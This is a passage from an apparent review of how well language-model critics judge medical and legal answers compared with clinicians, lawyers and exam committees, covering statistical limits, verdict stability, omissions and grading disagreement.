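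The method is unbiased, but it does not always reduce the number of expert labels needed. A's many false alarms make the correction so variable that the simple version would need about 2.5 times as many doctors' labels as using no critic. An improved version gives the critic less weight when its verdicts correlate weakly with the experts'. With the best weight, this version is never less precise than the experts' labels alone.

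Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that with such a random sample and pass-or-fail verdicts, no other unbiased method can do better unless it uses information about the individual questions. They also calculated that each expert label used with a critic is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels without one, where ρ is the correlation between the critic's verdicts and the experts'. This limit holds however many answers the critic judges. For A, ρ is about 0.48, so 1,000 labels are worth at most about 1,290 without a critic. For B, ρ is about 0.58 and the limit is about 1,510. B is therefore more useful for estimating the fault rate, even though A is better at catching dangerous answers.

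Their main result is that this factor cannot exceed 2 if the critic makes at least as many mistakes as the policy model. Critic A does, with 510 wrong verdicts compared with the policy model's 200 dangerous answers. A more accurate critic can save more expert labels, but the accuracy required rises very quickly. For each expert label to be worth ten, the critic could make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the policy model, which in the example means no more than 40 wrong verdicts on 10,000 answers.

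High agreement with experts does not guarantee any savings. Dorner and colleagues show that a critic's verdicts may be uncorrelated with the truth at any level of agreement short of perfect. High agreement also does not guarantee a correct ranking of policy models. A critic that agrees with experts on 95 percent of answers can overstate one model's score by 5 points and understate another's by 5, so without a correction its ranking is reliable only for models whose scores differ by more than 10 points.

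The experiments were consistent with the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts choosing between two answers, the factor always stayed below 2. Using a critic's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but it remained below 2 when the policy model was stronger than the critic. These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the measured factors may be out of date, but the mathematical limit does not depend on how recent the models are.

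Developers can get around the limit when judging is much easier than answering, for instance when the critic is given the correct dose. The limit also applies only to estimating an average, such as a fault rate. A critic that screens every reply can prevent harm even if it saves the developer few labels in testing.

### Stability

A critic that does well in one test may give different verdicts when someone repeats the test. For pairwise choices, the simplest check is to swap the order of the two answers. When Pakull and colleagues did this with pairs of discharge summaries, the models reversed their choice on 17 to 34 percent of the pairs. Developers can count a reversed choice as a tie, which removes the advantage of position, but the reversal still shows that the critic's choice was unstable. For a critic that judges single answers, they can reorder the rubric's criteria or the retrieved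 documents.

Running the critic again on the same input can also change the result, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini changed 8 percent of its pairwise verdicts at a temperature of 1, which allows a fair amount of randomness. If a critic that screens answers changed its verdicts as often, it would change 800 of 10,000, four times the number of dangerous answers in the example. Lowering the temperature makes verdicts more repeatable but doesn't give the critic more information. The same paper found that a critic's own probabilities left 43 percent of the pairs uncertain, so reruns may reveal only part of its uncertainty.

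A developer can test whether a critic is sensitive to wording by asking it the same question in different ways. For the man with chest pain, one prompt might ask whether the reply tells him to call emergency services now, and another whether a patient who followed the reply would call them at once. If the verdict changes, either the critic is reacting to the wording or the two prompts differ in a way that the rubric's author should resolve. More detailed instructions don't reliably fix this. In Pakull and colleagues' tests, adding written rules to the prompt made some critics worse at scoring nursing summaries.

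Stability alone doesn't show that a critic is accurate, because a critic that calls every answer safe is perfectly stable. The developer should therefore calculate recall and the false alarm rate for each order, run and wording, and report the worst results along with the average. These results apply only to the version of the critic that was tested. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), scores for single answers would probably shift more than pairwise choices when the judging model changes. Before reusing a cutoff with a new version of the critic, the developer should test that version at the same cutoff on the expert-labelled answers.

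## How well critics judge medical answers

Studies comparing critics with clinicians have produced very different results. One critic gave the same verdict as doctors on 93 percent of an assistant's exchanges with surgical patients. Other critics of about the same generation could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones. The main reason seems to be that their tasks differed. The first critic was given clinical guidance and detailed rules, while the others had to work out for themselves what an answer should have contained.

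### Checking answers against evidence

The 93 percent comes from the Mayo Clinic, where patients could ask an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash about their operations. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients. Two doctors independently labelled whether each question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant handled it properly. For example, the assistant was supposed to decline questions about insurance. The doctors settled disagreements by discussion, with a third doctor if necessary.

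The critic was also Gemini 2.5 Flash. It received the question, the type of operation, the reply, the passages the assistant had retrieved, and other approved clinical guidance. Its prompt turned the doctors' criteria into a series of decisions, with worked examples. The researchers refined the prompt on 132 questions that doctors had made up, and did not change it again before the test on real patients' questions.

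| Doctors' verdict | Critic says correct | Critic says incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (928 exchanges) | 878 | 50 |
| Incorrect (357 exchanges) | 35 | 322 |

The critic's recall was therefore 90 percent and its false alarm rate 5.4 percent. Its kappa was 0.84 on this table, and 0.85 when Collaco and colleagues also counted whether the question was in scope. Kappa depends on how common faults are, and 28 percent of the assistant's replies were faulty. If only 2 percent had been faulty, kappa would have been about 0.38 at the same error rates, and three out of four flags would have been false alarms.

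The recall figure also combines very different faults. Doctors marked a reply as incorrect if it gave wrong advice, offered no information, or sent a patient to the emergency services unnecessarily. A critic can recognise "I don't have that information" much more easily than a wrong instruction about restarting a blood thinner. A hospital therefore can't use the 90 percent figure to work out how many dangerous replies would get through.

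The assistant and critic were the same model, so they might have shared errors. But the doctors labelled the replies independently of the critic, so any shared errors should appear among the 35 misses. The result is good evidence for this system, though Collaco and colleagues caution that it may not carry over to other hospitals or assistants.

VeriFact, a system by Chung and colleagues, has the narrower task of checking an account of a hospital stay against the patient's record. According to the review by Genovese and colleagues, it splits the account into separate statements, searches the record for evidence on each, and has a model decide whether the record supports it. Clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients. VeriFact matched their labels on about 93 percent of whole sentences and 89 percent of single claims. The clinicians agreed with one another on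 67 to 89 percent of statements, depending on the type. VeriFact didn't necessarily outperform them, because it was scored against their combined labels.

VeriFact often marked doctors' statements as unsupported because the doctors had mentioned things they knew about the patient that were not in the record.

Instructions that are too literal can also make a critic reject sound statements. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) tested critics on notes that a model had written from 100 consultations. When they told the critic to accept only what someone had explicitly said, it flagged 35.2 percent of the claims as invented, while human annotators flagged 10.4 percent. For example, if a patient described burning stomach pain and took antacids, such a critic would reject "likely peptic ulcer", although it is an ordinary working diagnosis. When the researchers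 allowed reasonable medical inferences and gave the critic a database of medical terms, its rate fell to 9.1 percent. That is close to the annotators' rate, but the critic and the annotators may have flagged different claims. The researchers work for Augnito, a vendor in this field, so an independent replication would be useful.

Some errors can be detected without outside evidence. In a study by Brake and Schaaf, which Genovese and colleagues also describe, Llama 2 70B checked 40 clinical notes for internal contradictions. The model is very old by current standards, but its agreement with human reviewers (kappa) was 1.00 for contradictions about a patient's gender and 0.79 for age. Agreement was only 0.32 for body parts, perhaps because recognising those contradictions requires some knowledge of anatomy.

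### Scoring clinical summaries

Critics also score the quality of whole summaries, which takes more judgment than checking single statements. The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument, or PDSQI-9, is a rubric that covers nine qualities of a summary, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. Genovese and colleagues report that when OpenAI's o3-mini applied it to summaries of patient records, the model's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with clinicians' scores and a median difference of zero. The model took 22 seconds per summary, while doctors took about ten minutes.

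Pakull and colleagues used an adapted version of the same rubric in their audit at a German university hospital, published in November 2026. They tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, because European data protection law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. The critics were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Google's MedGemma 27B, Mistral's Magistral Small and three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Two of the Qwen3 models were versions of the same 235-billion-parameter model, one of which reasons at length before it answers. The audit covered four sets of German texts:

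| Texts | What the experts did |
|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Three or four clinicians scored seven qualities from 1 to 5 |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | At least four raters scored eight qualities from 1 to 5 and checked for stigmatising language |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one human-written and one by a model | Four clinicians chose the better summary on five criteria |
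| 710 sections of letters explaining a tumour board's advice to patients | Two oncologists marked errors and rated their severity |

The critics' overall agreement with the experts on the two sets of scored summaries ranged from 0.62 to 0.87 on Gwet's coefficient, so the better critics looked about as good as o3-mini had. The researchers then calculated what would change if a single critic replaced the expert panel, using a critic and prompt that had matched the experts well on each type of judgment. The chosen critic gave a different score from the panel in 57.2 percent of cases, changed the winner in 41.7 percent of pairwise comparisons, and missed 10.2 percent of the major and critical errors.

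The coefficient can be high even when scores often differ, because it gives almost full credit to scores that are close. On a five-point scale with quadratic weights, a score that is one point off earns 1 − (1/4)², or about 0.94. A critic that rated every summary exactly one point too high would therefore have a weighted agreement of about 94 percent before the correction for chance.

The critic that Pakull and colleagues chose for scoring, gpt-oss-120b, sometimes came close to doing this. It overrated the brevity of almost every report summary, by 1.3 points on average, and overrated accuracy by 0.7 points. It underrated the thoroughness of the nursing summaries by about one point. These errors do little harm if a developer is only comparing two versions of a system, because the bias is likely to affect both in the same way. They matter much more if a hospital sets a minimum score for accuracy,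 because the critic would pass summaries that clinicians had scored below that minimum.

The 57.2 percent is less bad than it sounds, because clinicians don't always give the same score either. The study's benchmark for a human rater was an average error of 0.53 points on report summaries and 0.82 on nursing summaries. All the critics did significantly worse than this on report summaries, but most roughly matched it on nursing summaries.

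In the pairwise comparisons, clinicians preferred the human-written discharge summary 84.6 percent of the time and the model's 7.4 percent, with the rest ties. The critic chose the model's summary 33.7 percent of the time and never declared a tie. Pakull and colleagues conclude that critics favour model-written text. When they swapped the order of the two summaries, all six critics switched to the model's summary more often than to the human one. The researchers suspect that critics favour surface features typical of model output. One of the critics had written the model summaries, but other critics switched to those summaries more often than it did, so self-preference is probably not the main cause.

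The swap test is weaker evidence than it appears, because a critic that always favoured the first summary would also choose the human one in one order and the model's in the other. Careless mistakes would also raise the model's share, since clinicians so rarely chose its summaries. MedGemma's results are stronger evidence of a bias towards model-written text, because averaged over both orders it matched the clinicians in about 42 percent of comparisons, slightly below the 50 percent expected by chance. Genovese and colleagues also describe earlier work in which GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones, even when people preferred the human-written ones. A bias therefore seems likely, but 35 pairs are too few to establish its size, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of pairs whose winner changed runs from 27 to 58 percent.

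Of the four tasks, checking letters to cancer patients is the closest to safety screening. Recall ranged from 0.13 for MedGemma to 0.90 for the large Qwen3 model without extended reasoning, both with detailed rules in the prompt. The 10.2 percent of errors missed is the result for the best critic, which also raised many false alarms. Some of its misses may have been debatable, because the researchers counted a section as faulty if either oncologist had marked a serious error in it.

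With the same prompt, the reasoning version of the large Qwen3 model had a recall of only 0.62, although a larger share of its flags were correct. Reasoning may have made the model flag errors less readily rather than recognise them less well, and a different cutoff could partly correct this. But a hospital that chose the reasoning version expecting it to be safer would have missed about four in ten serious errors.

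In Pakull and colleagues' study, the critics' average error fell slightly as the experts' agreement rose, so clear cases were probably not harder for the critics, though they were not much easier either. The study also reports that critics diverged from the experts most where the experts were unanimous, but its measure compares the full spread of ratings, so a single deviation counts most heavily when all the experts gave the same score.

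No prompt improved all three kinds of judgment for any model. Worked examples raised accuracy in the pairwise comparisons for all six critics, by 14 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but lowered the large Qwen3 model's recall of errors by 15 points. Detailed rules made the scores less accurate for every model. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which written guidelines instead reduced GPT-4o's average error in scoring medical answers from 1.20 to 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 3, but that study had only 94 sets of questions and answers and a single human reviewer. Because the same prompt can improve one kind of judgment and worsen another, a hospital should test a prompt on the task for which it will use the critic.

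### False statements and omissions

Critics tend to judge whether an answer is accurate better than whether it is complete. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, measured both in ophthalmology. They collected 400 questions from public comments on eye-care videos and had four models answer them under four different prompts. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3 judged the answers, and Llama 3.3 70B decided when the two disagreed. These critics had a reference answer from an ophthalmologist for each question. The same ophthalmologist and a trainee then independently judged 640 of the answers. Cohen's kappa was as follows:

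| | Accuracy | Completeness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics and ophthalmologist | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Critics and trainee | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Ophthalmologist and trainee | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The results probably overstate how well the critics judge accuracy, because the critics compared the answers with references written by one of the two doctors who tested them. On completeness, the critics agreed with each doctor less than the doctors agreed with each other, even though the critics had the references. Bulla and colleagues also defined completeness leniently, counting an answer as complete if it addressed every medical question the user had explicitly asked, even if it left out a danger the user had not thought of.

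Omissions of the second kind are more dangerous. Suppose a 60-year-old asks whether it is normal to see floaters, and an answer says they are common with age and usually harmless. Both statements are true, so a critic that checks them against a textbook will find no error. But a sudden burst of floaters with flashes of light can mean the retina is detaching, and the answer doesn't tell the reader to get urgent care for these symptoms.

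To find an omission like this, the critic has to identify what else the answer could have included and then decide which of those things this patient needs to know. The second step is difficult because every answer leaves something out, and a critic that searches hard for omissions will mostly find ones that don't matter.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* tests critics on the more demanding kind of completeness. The critics were GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with additional medical training. One of the two datasets, MedExpert, contains 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had listed what each answer left out and how much harm each omission could cause. The researchers counted an answer as incomplete if it had at least one omission of moderate or greater severity, as 34 percent did. The critics rated the answers on a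 three-point scale, on a five-point scale of potential harm, or against checklists they wrote themselves for each question.

On MedExpert, the critics' area under the ROC curve was between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing. The best result on the second dataset, built from OpenAI's benchmark HealthBench, was 0.66. Clinicians who wanted the critics to catch 90 percent of the incomplete answers would still have to review 90 to 92 percent of all answers, about as many as if answers were flagged at random. With its own checklists, GPT-5 Mini caught every incomplete answer in MedExpert, but only 34 percent of the answers it flagged were incomplete. Since 34 percent of all answers in the set are incomplete, it must have flagged nearly every answer.

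Giving critics more guidance mainly changed how often they objected. With worked examples and an instruction to look for missing information, Llama's recall on the HealthBench questions rose from 4 to 47 percent on the three-point scale. Its area under the curve rose from 0.53 to 0.63, but GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58 with the same guidance.

The critics often failed to detect omissions and to judge whether they mattered. In 49 to 77 percent of the misses, depending on the rating method, the critic's explanation gave no sign that it had detected the omission the clinician identified. When given worked examples, critics detected more of these omissions but also dismissed more of them as unimportant. In 50 to 81 percent of the false alarms, they objected to a gap that the clinician considered inessential. Similarly, half of the Mayo Clinic critic's 50 false alarms concerned replies that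 it rated as incomplete or not specific enough but that the doctors had accepted.

Even when a critic and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often cited different omissions. Their explanations agreed fully in 24.6 percent of these shared verdicts, partly in 45.2 percent, and not at all in 30.2 percent. In one case, a pregnant woman had asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn her to avoid weights that could drop on her abdomen. The critic's objection was that it didn't say when to stop exercising and seek care, or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia that rule out weightlifting. If a model revised answers to address the critic's objections, the clinician's concerns would often remain unresolved.

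These percentages may be unreliable because GPT-5 Mini, one of the critics, also judged whether the explanations matched. The study also doesn't report how often two clinicians' explanations match, and clinicians might name different omissions too. In the weightlifting case, the critic's objection seems at least as important as the clinician's.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* also casts doubt on the 89 percent agreement with experts about missing content that Diekmann and colleagues found for OpenBioLLM-70B. It asked the model essentially the same question on the same three-point scale, and the model reported a serious omission in only about 1 percent of the incomplete answers. The high agreement may therefore only mean that serious omissions were rare in the earlier study.

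### When doctors write the criteria

Critics have an easier task when doctors have written down what an answer must contain, as in the chest-pain rubric. HealthBench uses such criteria. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped develop it.

Critics come close to physicians at judging whether a medical answer meets a written criterion, according to Li, Akhtar and colleagues. They measure agreement with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met", and averages the results. Guessing scores about 0.5. Critics' agreement with physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, and physicians' agreement with one another from 0.57 to 0.73. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* cites a higher F1 of 0.79 for GPT-4.1, the best of the critics, possibly because it refers to a different version of the measure. Either figure leaves some disagreement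 despite the written criteria, and physicians evidently differ on whether an answer meets a criterion even when other physicians have already decided what the answer should contain.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* also warns about circular ground truth when using HealthBench's criteria. The researchers had no clinicians' verdicts on which of 1,281 answers were complete, so they had GPT-4.1 apply the physicians' criteria and labeled an answer incomplete if it met fewer than three quarters of them. When they gave the three critics the same criteria that had produced these labels, the area under the curve jumped to between 0.85 and 0.93.

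The researchers excluded these high figures from their main analysis because both sides of the comparison were models applying the same checklist. The figures show that models apply a checklist in similar ways, but not that they apply it as physicians would. For example, a criterion might require an answer to recommend urgent care, and the answer might say to see a doctor "soon". If GPT-4.1 and the critic both accept "soon", the critic appears to agree with the physicians, even though the physicians might have rejected the answer. HealthBench's own comparison is stronger evidence of whether models apply a checklist as physicians would, because physicians supplied the verdicts.

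The other HealthBench results in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* have a milder form of the same problem. The critics no longer had the checklist, but they were still scored against GPT-4.1's verdicts. By that standard, 77 percent of the answers were incomplete, even though HealthBench supplies all of them as ideal answers, so the threshold may have been too strict. The MedExpert results are better evidence because clinicians labelled those answers directly, but they cover only 108 questions in two fields.

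Developers can avoid circular ground truth by measuring the critic only against doctors' own labels for a random sample of answers. A model can still help draft the criteria, but if its verdicts become the standard, the test can't detect mistakes that the model and the critic share.

### What researchers have not tested

Li, Li and colleagues found 134 medical studies of critics from January 2023 to February 2026. They report that where researchers had compared critics with experts, the two often showed moderate to strong agreement, though this varied considerably with the task. In the 49 studies selected by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for partly structured assessments and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The studies used different measures, so these ranges are only a rough guide, but they fit the pattern that critics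 do best when the task specifies what to look for.

The low figures on complex reasoning partly reflect disagreement among clinicians. In MedHELM, a set of medical tests, a panel of critics had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, while the clinicians had 0.43 with one another. Developers may need to define the task more narrowly or accept that it has no single correct verdict.

Many of the 49 studies did little to check their critics. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the others had a median of three. Only one tested whether verdicts were fair across race, gender or similar characteristics. None tested whether a critic's verdicts stayed stable over time or properly accounted for the individual patient's circumstances. The ibuprofen and warfarin example shows why the last gap is especially serious. Few studies covered emergency medicine, paediatrics or surgery. The Mayo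 Clinic study has since added evidence from surgical patients, but only for one assistant.

Results from one medical task may not carry over to another, even within the same study. Collaco and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues, in which critics judged answers to questions from community health workers. The best critic performed as well as human evaluators on only 4 of 11 criteria.

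The critics in these comparisons with clinicians are mostly models from 2025 or earlier, and Pakull and colleagues excluded closed frontier models. Newer critics have probably learned more about what a medical answer should include, so they may judge completeness considerably better. Their judgments may still depend on the evidence they are given, as Claude Opus 5.5's did on the solar-cell questions. A hospital using such a model to look for omissions should test it on answers whose omissions its own clinicians have listed.

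## How well critics judge legal answers

In 2025, researchers had three language models take the written exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model drafted a judgment from a case description. To pass, a candidate needs at least 50 of 100 points and must not make a cardinal error, a fundamental mistake that fails the judgment regardless of its score. The official examining committee gave the three judgments 37, 30 and 8 points and found cardinal errors in all of them. GPT-4o, acting as the critic, gave the same judgments 88, 90 and 85 points.

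Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, break these scores down. In each cell, the committee's points come first and the critic's second:

| Author of the judgment | Legal provisions (max. 30) | Analysis of facts (max. 30) | Language and style (max. 10) | Total (max. 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 5 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 8 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
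| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 0 / 28 | 4 / 25 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

The committee and the critic roughly agreed on the language of the two better judgments. Most of the difference in their total scores comes from the scores for law and facts.

### What the Polish critic overlooked

Karp and colleagues gave the critic the official criteria and a key with twelve points of correct legal analysis, which covered the deadline, the fee, the size of the panel and the outcome. The critic still gave high marks, and its comments, printed in the paper's appendix, help explain why.

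The dispute concerned an incomplete document in a company's bid. According to the key, the public body should have asked the company to complete the document under Article 107(2) of the procurement law instead of rejecting the bid. Bielik's judgment relied on Article 107(3), which concerns a ban on adding to documents, and the committee concluded that the judgment had misidentified the core legal issue. The critic flagged that the judgment discussed the wrong paragraph, but called this a "minor discrepancy" and deducted 2 of 30 points. Its prompt did not mention cardinal errors or give the point value of each item in the key, so the critic had to determine how serious the mistake was.

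The critic missed other errors. Claude's judgment cited articles that do not exist, but the critic, which had no copy of the statute to check, described the judgment's provisions as correctly referenced. Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal it was deciding, an error a reader can spot without legal training. Karp and colleagues also report that all three judgments named a panel of three when the correct answer in the key was one, although elsewhere they describe Claude's mistake as naming one instead of three. The critic never mentioned the panel.

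The output format may have contributed. For each criterion, the prompt required the critic to give a score before describing the faults.

Good writing can mislead people too. Committee members said the models' judgments looked formally correct at first glance, and one remark about GPT-4.1's was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A client without legal training may be unable to read an answer as carefully as the committee did.

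The experiment was small, and its critic was already dated in 2025. Karp and colleagues did not give the critic any judgments by human candidates, so they could not check whether it would score a good one higher. The committee also knew that models had written the judgments, which may have made it harsher, though its members denied this. But such bias is unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points, especially since some of the errors, such as citations of nonexistent articles, are matters of fact.

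### Studies in which critics came close to lawyers

Larger studies have found much better agreement. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested critics on solutions to German legal cases. The figures for three other studies come from the survey by Nagl, who also led *BenGER*: Legal Research Bench, a set of research questions in American law; *LEXam*, the Swiss exam benchmark; and PLawBench, the Chinese practice benchmark by Shi and colleagues.

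| Study | What the critic received | Critic with lawyers | Lawyers with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench | Attorneys' yes-or-no criteria | Kappa 0.71 to 0.73 | Kappa 0.64 |
| Nagl and colleagues | Reference solution and ten general criteria | Correlation 0.76 | Intraclass correlation 0.63 |
| *LEXam* | Professor's reference answer | Passes the alternative annotator test | Weighted kappa 0.49 |
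| PLawBench | Experts' criteria for each task | Correlation 0.72 to 0.86 | Correlation 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Lee, On and colleagues | Issues and conclusions from the court's judgment | Krippendorff's alpha 0.62 to 0.74 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.87 |
| Chen and colleagues | Experts' yes-or-no criteria | Kappa 0.59 | Not reported |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the studies. Even within a row, the two figures may not be comparable. In Legal Research Bench, critics from three companies seem to do better than the attorneys, but the study compared each critic with the majority of three attorneys and each attorney with only one other attorney, which favours the critics. In *LEXam*, the critics passed a test that treats critics and experts alike, but the three experts agreed with one another only moderately, so the standard was not very demanding.

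Nagl and colleagues' study shows that a critic's grade for a single answer can be well off even with a correlation of 0.76. They collected 45 solutions to 15 cases. For each case, one person worked without AI, another worked with it, and a model wrote the third solution. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing how it was produced. The critic, GPT-5.4-mini, was about as strict as the reviewers on average, with a difference of 0.01 points out of 100. But on a typical solution, its grade was 2.7 points away from their average on the German scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. Its agreement with the reviewers on which solutions passed had a kappa of 0.60.

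The researchers also used the alternative annotator test to see whether a critic could replace one of the reviewers. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each did well enough against three of the five reviewers to pass, while the other four critics failed. On model-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini did not win against any reviewer, and the other critics also did worse. These results are very uncertain because each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 of the solutions. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's result on human-written solutions runs from 15 to 95 percent of reviewers. Still, the weaker results on model-written solutions are more relevant, because a critic that screens a legal assistant's answers will mostly see model-written text, as the critic in the Polish exam did.

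In Lee, On and colleagues' study, the lawyers agreed with one another more than the critics agreed with them. The critics in the table's range were models from OpenAI and Google. An error analysis of one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found that it was too lenient, often giving credit for an issue when the answer discussed a similar but different legal concept. For instance, it might accept a discussion of misrepresentation where the court had decided a question of mistake. Small critics did much worse, with an alpha of 0.20 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 0.53 for the 12-billion-parameter version. Even with a detailed rubric, a critic therefore needs at least enough legal knowledge to recognise when two terms have different meanings.

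Not all critics are lenient. *Beyond Case Law* compared answers about Korean fire-safety law with official answers, and its critic was stricter than the human raters. The raters were two of the paper's authors, who work in data science, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the critic agrees with lawyers.

Chen and colleagues had three legal experts score six models' answers to a sample of 50 questions. The critic, Qwen3.6-27B, gave the same verdict as an expert on 79 percent of the criteria. Each question had about 19 criteria, so the critic and the expert disagreed on roughly four per answer. Some of these disagreements may reflect differences among the experts, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with one another.

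### What the successful critics had in common

In all of these studies, the critic received legal content from a lawyer, a court or a public agency. Critics without it have done badly. According to Nagl, when open models graded German criminal-law solutions without a sample solution or rubric, the correlation between their grades and human grades was near zero. Another critic judged correctness by general criteria alone, and its judgments had a correlation of 0.02 to 0.08 with those of legal experts.

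But the Polish critic had an answer key, so giving a critic the legal substance is not enough to make it judge well. In a Swiss study covered in Nagl's survey, the critic also had a reference for each headnote (a short summary of the legal points in a court decision) it judged. Its ratings correlated with those of experts at only 0.26, no better than a simple count of the words shared by the headnote and its reference.

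How the critic used the material probably matters too. In Legal Research Bench and in the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Lee, On and colleagues, the critic judged each requirement separately. When the points for each requirement are fixed in advance, a critic that finds a wrong legal basis can't treat it as a minor error and deduct only 2 points. The Polish critic had to turn a twelve-point key into separate scores for legal provisions, the facts and other criteria.

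Nagl and colleagues' results complicate this explanation, because their critic also scored general qualities, such as knowledge of the law, yet wasn't too lenient on average. That critic was a newer model, and its prompt closely followed German grading practice. Karp and colleagues didn't test separate criteria or a newer critic on the Polish judgments, so their study can't show which change would have helped most.

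Some of the contrast also comes from how the studies measure success. As Nagl points out, a critic's grades can correlate perfectly with a lawyer's even if every grade is three points too high. On the German scale, such a critic would raise a failing 2 to a passing 5. Even the Polish critic ranked Bielik's judgment last, as the committee did, but its scores for the best and worst judgments differed by only 5 points, while the committee's differed by 29.

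Ranking whole systems is easier still, because errors on individual answers partly cancel out. In a study of German court press releases, a critic's ranking of ten systems correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.94. Chen and colleagues' critic ordered 90 percent of model pairs as the experts did, although it disagreed with them on a fifth of the criteria. A developer choosing between two models can use such a critic with some confidence, but the canceling of errors across hundreds of answers doesn't help a client who receives only one.

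### How much lawyers disagree

The reliability of 0.58 for a single American law professor's grade is not unusually low for law. In a German study by Hufeld, 15 or 16 graders from a pool of 23 marked each of 15 beginners' exams. They had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on the 18-point scale, and only 42 percent of grades fell within a point of the script's average. A script averaging 6 could therefore fail with a 3 from one grader and pass comfortably with a 9 from another.

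In Nagl and colleagues' study, the highest and lowest grades for each solution were on average 5.2 points apart, which they treat as similar to Hufeld's 6.47. But each solution had only three reviewers, compared with Hufeld's fifteen, and this gap normally widens as more people grade. The 5.2-point gap therefore suggests more disagreement than Hufeld's, even though Nagl's reviewers shared a rubric. Nagl's cases were also harder, which may be part of the reason.

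Lawyers can agree much more closely when the question is narrower. The Korean lawyers in Lee, On and colleagues' study agreed closely because they only had to decide whether an answer raised an issue and reached the court's conclusion on it. The researchers also included only cases in which the law determines the final order, which excluded discretionary decisions such as criminal sentences. These choices make the test more reliable, but they remove much of what lawyers argue about.

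Disagreement among lawyers limits how closely any critic can match one of them, but it does not account for how far the Polish critic's scores were from the committee's. On the 100-point version of Nagl and colleagues' scale, the reviewers' highest and lowest scores were 23.9 points apart on average. The smallest gap between the Polish critic and the committee was more than twice as large.

### Minority readings

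Sometimes lawyers disagree because the law supports more than one answer. A Thai study in Nagl's survey looked at how critics handle this. Three examiners graded 15 answers to bar exam questions, some written by people and some by models. Where the grading regulation didn't cover a point, the examiners split into a majority and a minority, each with a defensible reading. Of the 26 critics, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's reading.

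Following the majority is a reasonable way to predict the most likely grade. It is less helpful to a client, who needs to know about the minority reading because an opponent may argue it in court. Adding critics may not reveal that reading, since the study's three critics agreed with one another more than the three examiners did. A developer who treats unanimous critics as a sign that a legal question is settled could therefore send out confident advice on a point that divides lawyers.

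Clearer grading rules reduced the problem. The examiners' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36, compared with 0.75 where the regulation was explicit. However, the study's 15 answers are too few to show how often critics miss minority readings. The study also concerns examiners who disagreed about the same answer, so it doesn't test whether critics recognise a candidate's unusual but sound solution.

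Nagl and colleagues provide some evidence on that second question. Their critic differed from the reviewers especially when a solution reached its result through different reasoning from the reference solution.

Using court judgments as references raises a similar difficulty. Lee, On and colleagues count an answer's conclusion on an issue as wrong if it differs from a Korean district court's conclusion. But a higher court may later reverse the district court, and the losing side may have had a respectable argument. The rubric measures how well an answer predicts the court's decision. Such a prediction is useful to a client but is only part of good advice, because a lawyer would also want to know how strong the other side's case was.

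### Comparing legal answers in pairs

Lawyers who disagree about how many points an answer deserves might agree more easily on which of two answers is better. In *JudgmentBench*, attorneys judged answers to 30 tasks of the kind that large law firms handle. Their pairwise choices matched the intended order of quality far better than their rubric scores did.

The critic in the same experiment, GPT-5.4, gained less from pairwise choices. Its correlation with the attorneys' own orderings was 0.20 when it used the rubric and 0.38 when it compared answers in pairs. That is still weak, so a critic may judge pairs poorly even when attorneys judge them well.

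The design probably favoured pairwise choices because, according to Nagl, all aspects of quality rose or fell together across the three artificial levels. An attorney could choose the better answer on general impression. But real answers are often better in one respect and worse in another. One memo might identify the right cause of action but miss the filing deadline, while another gets the deadline right but analyses the wrong claim. An attorney comparing them has to decide which fault matters more, and a rubric records that decision in its weights.

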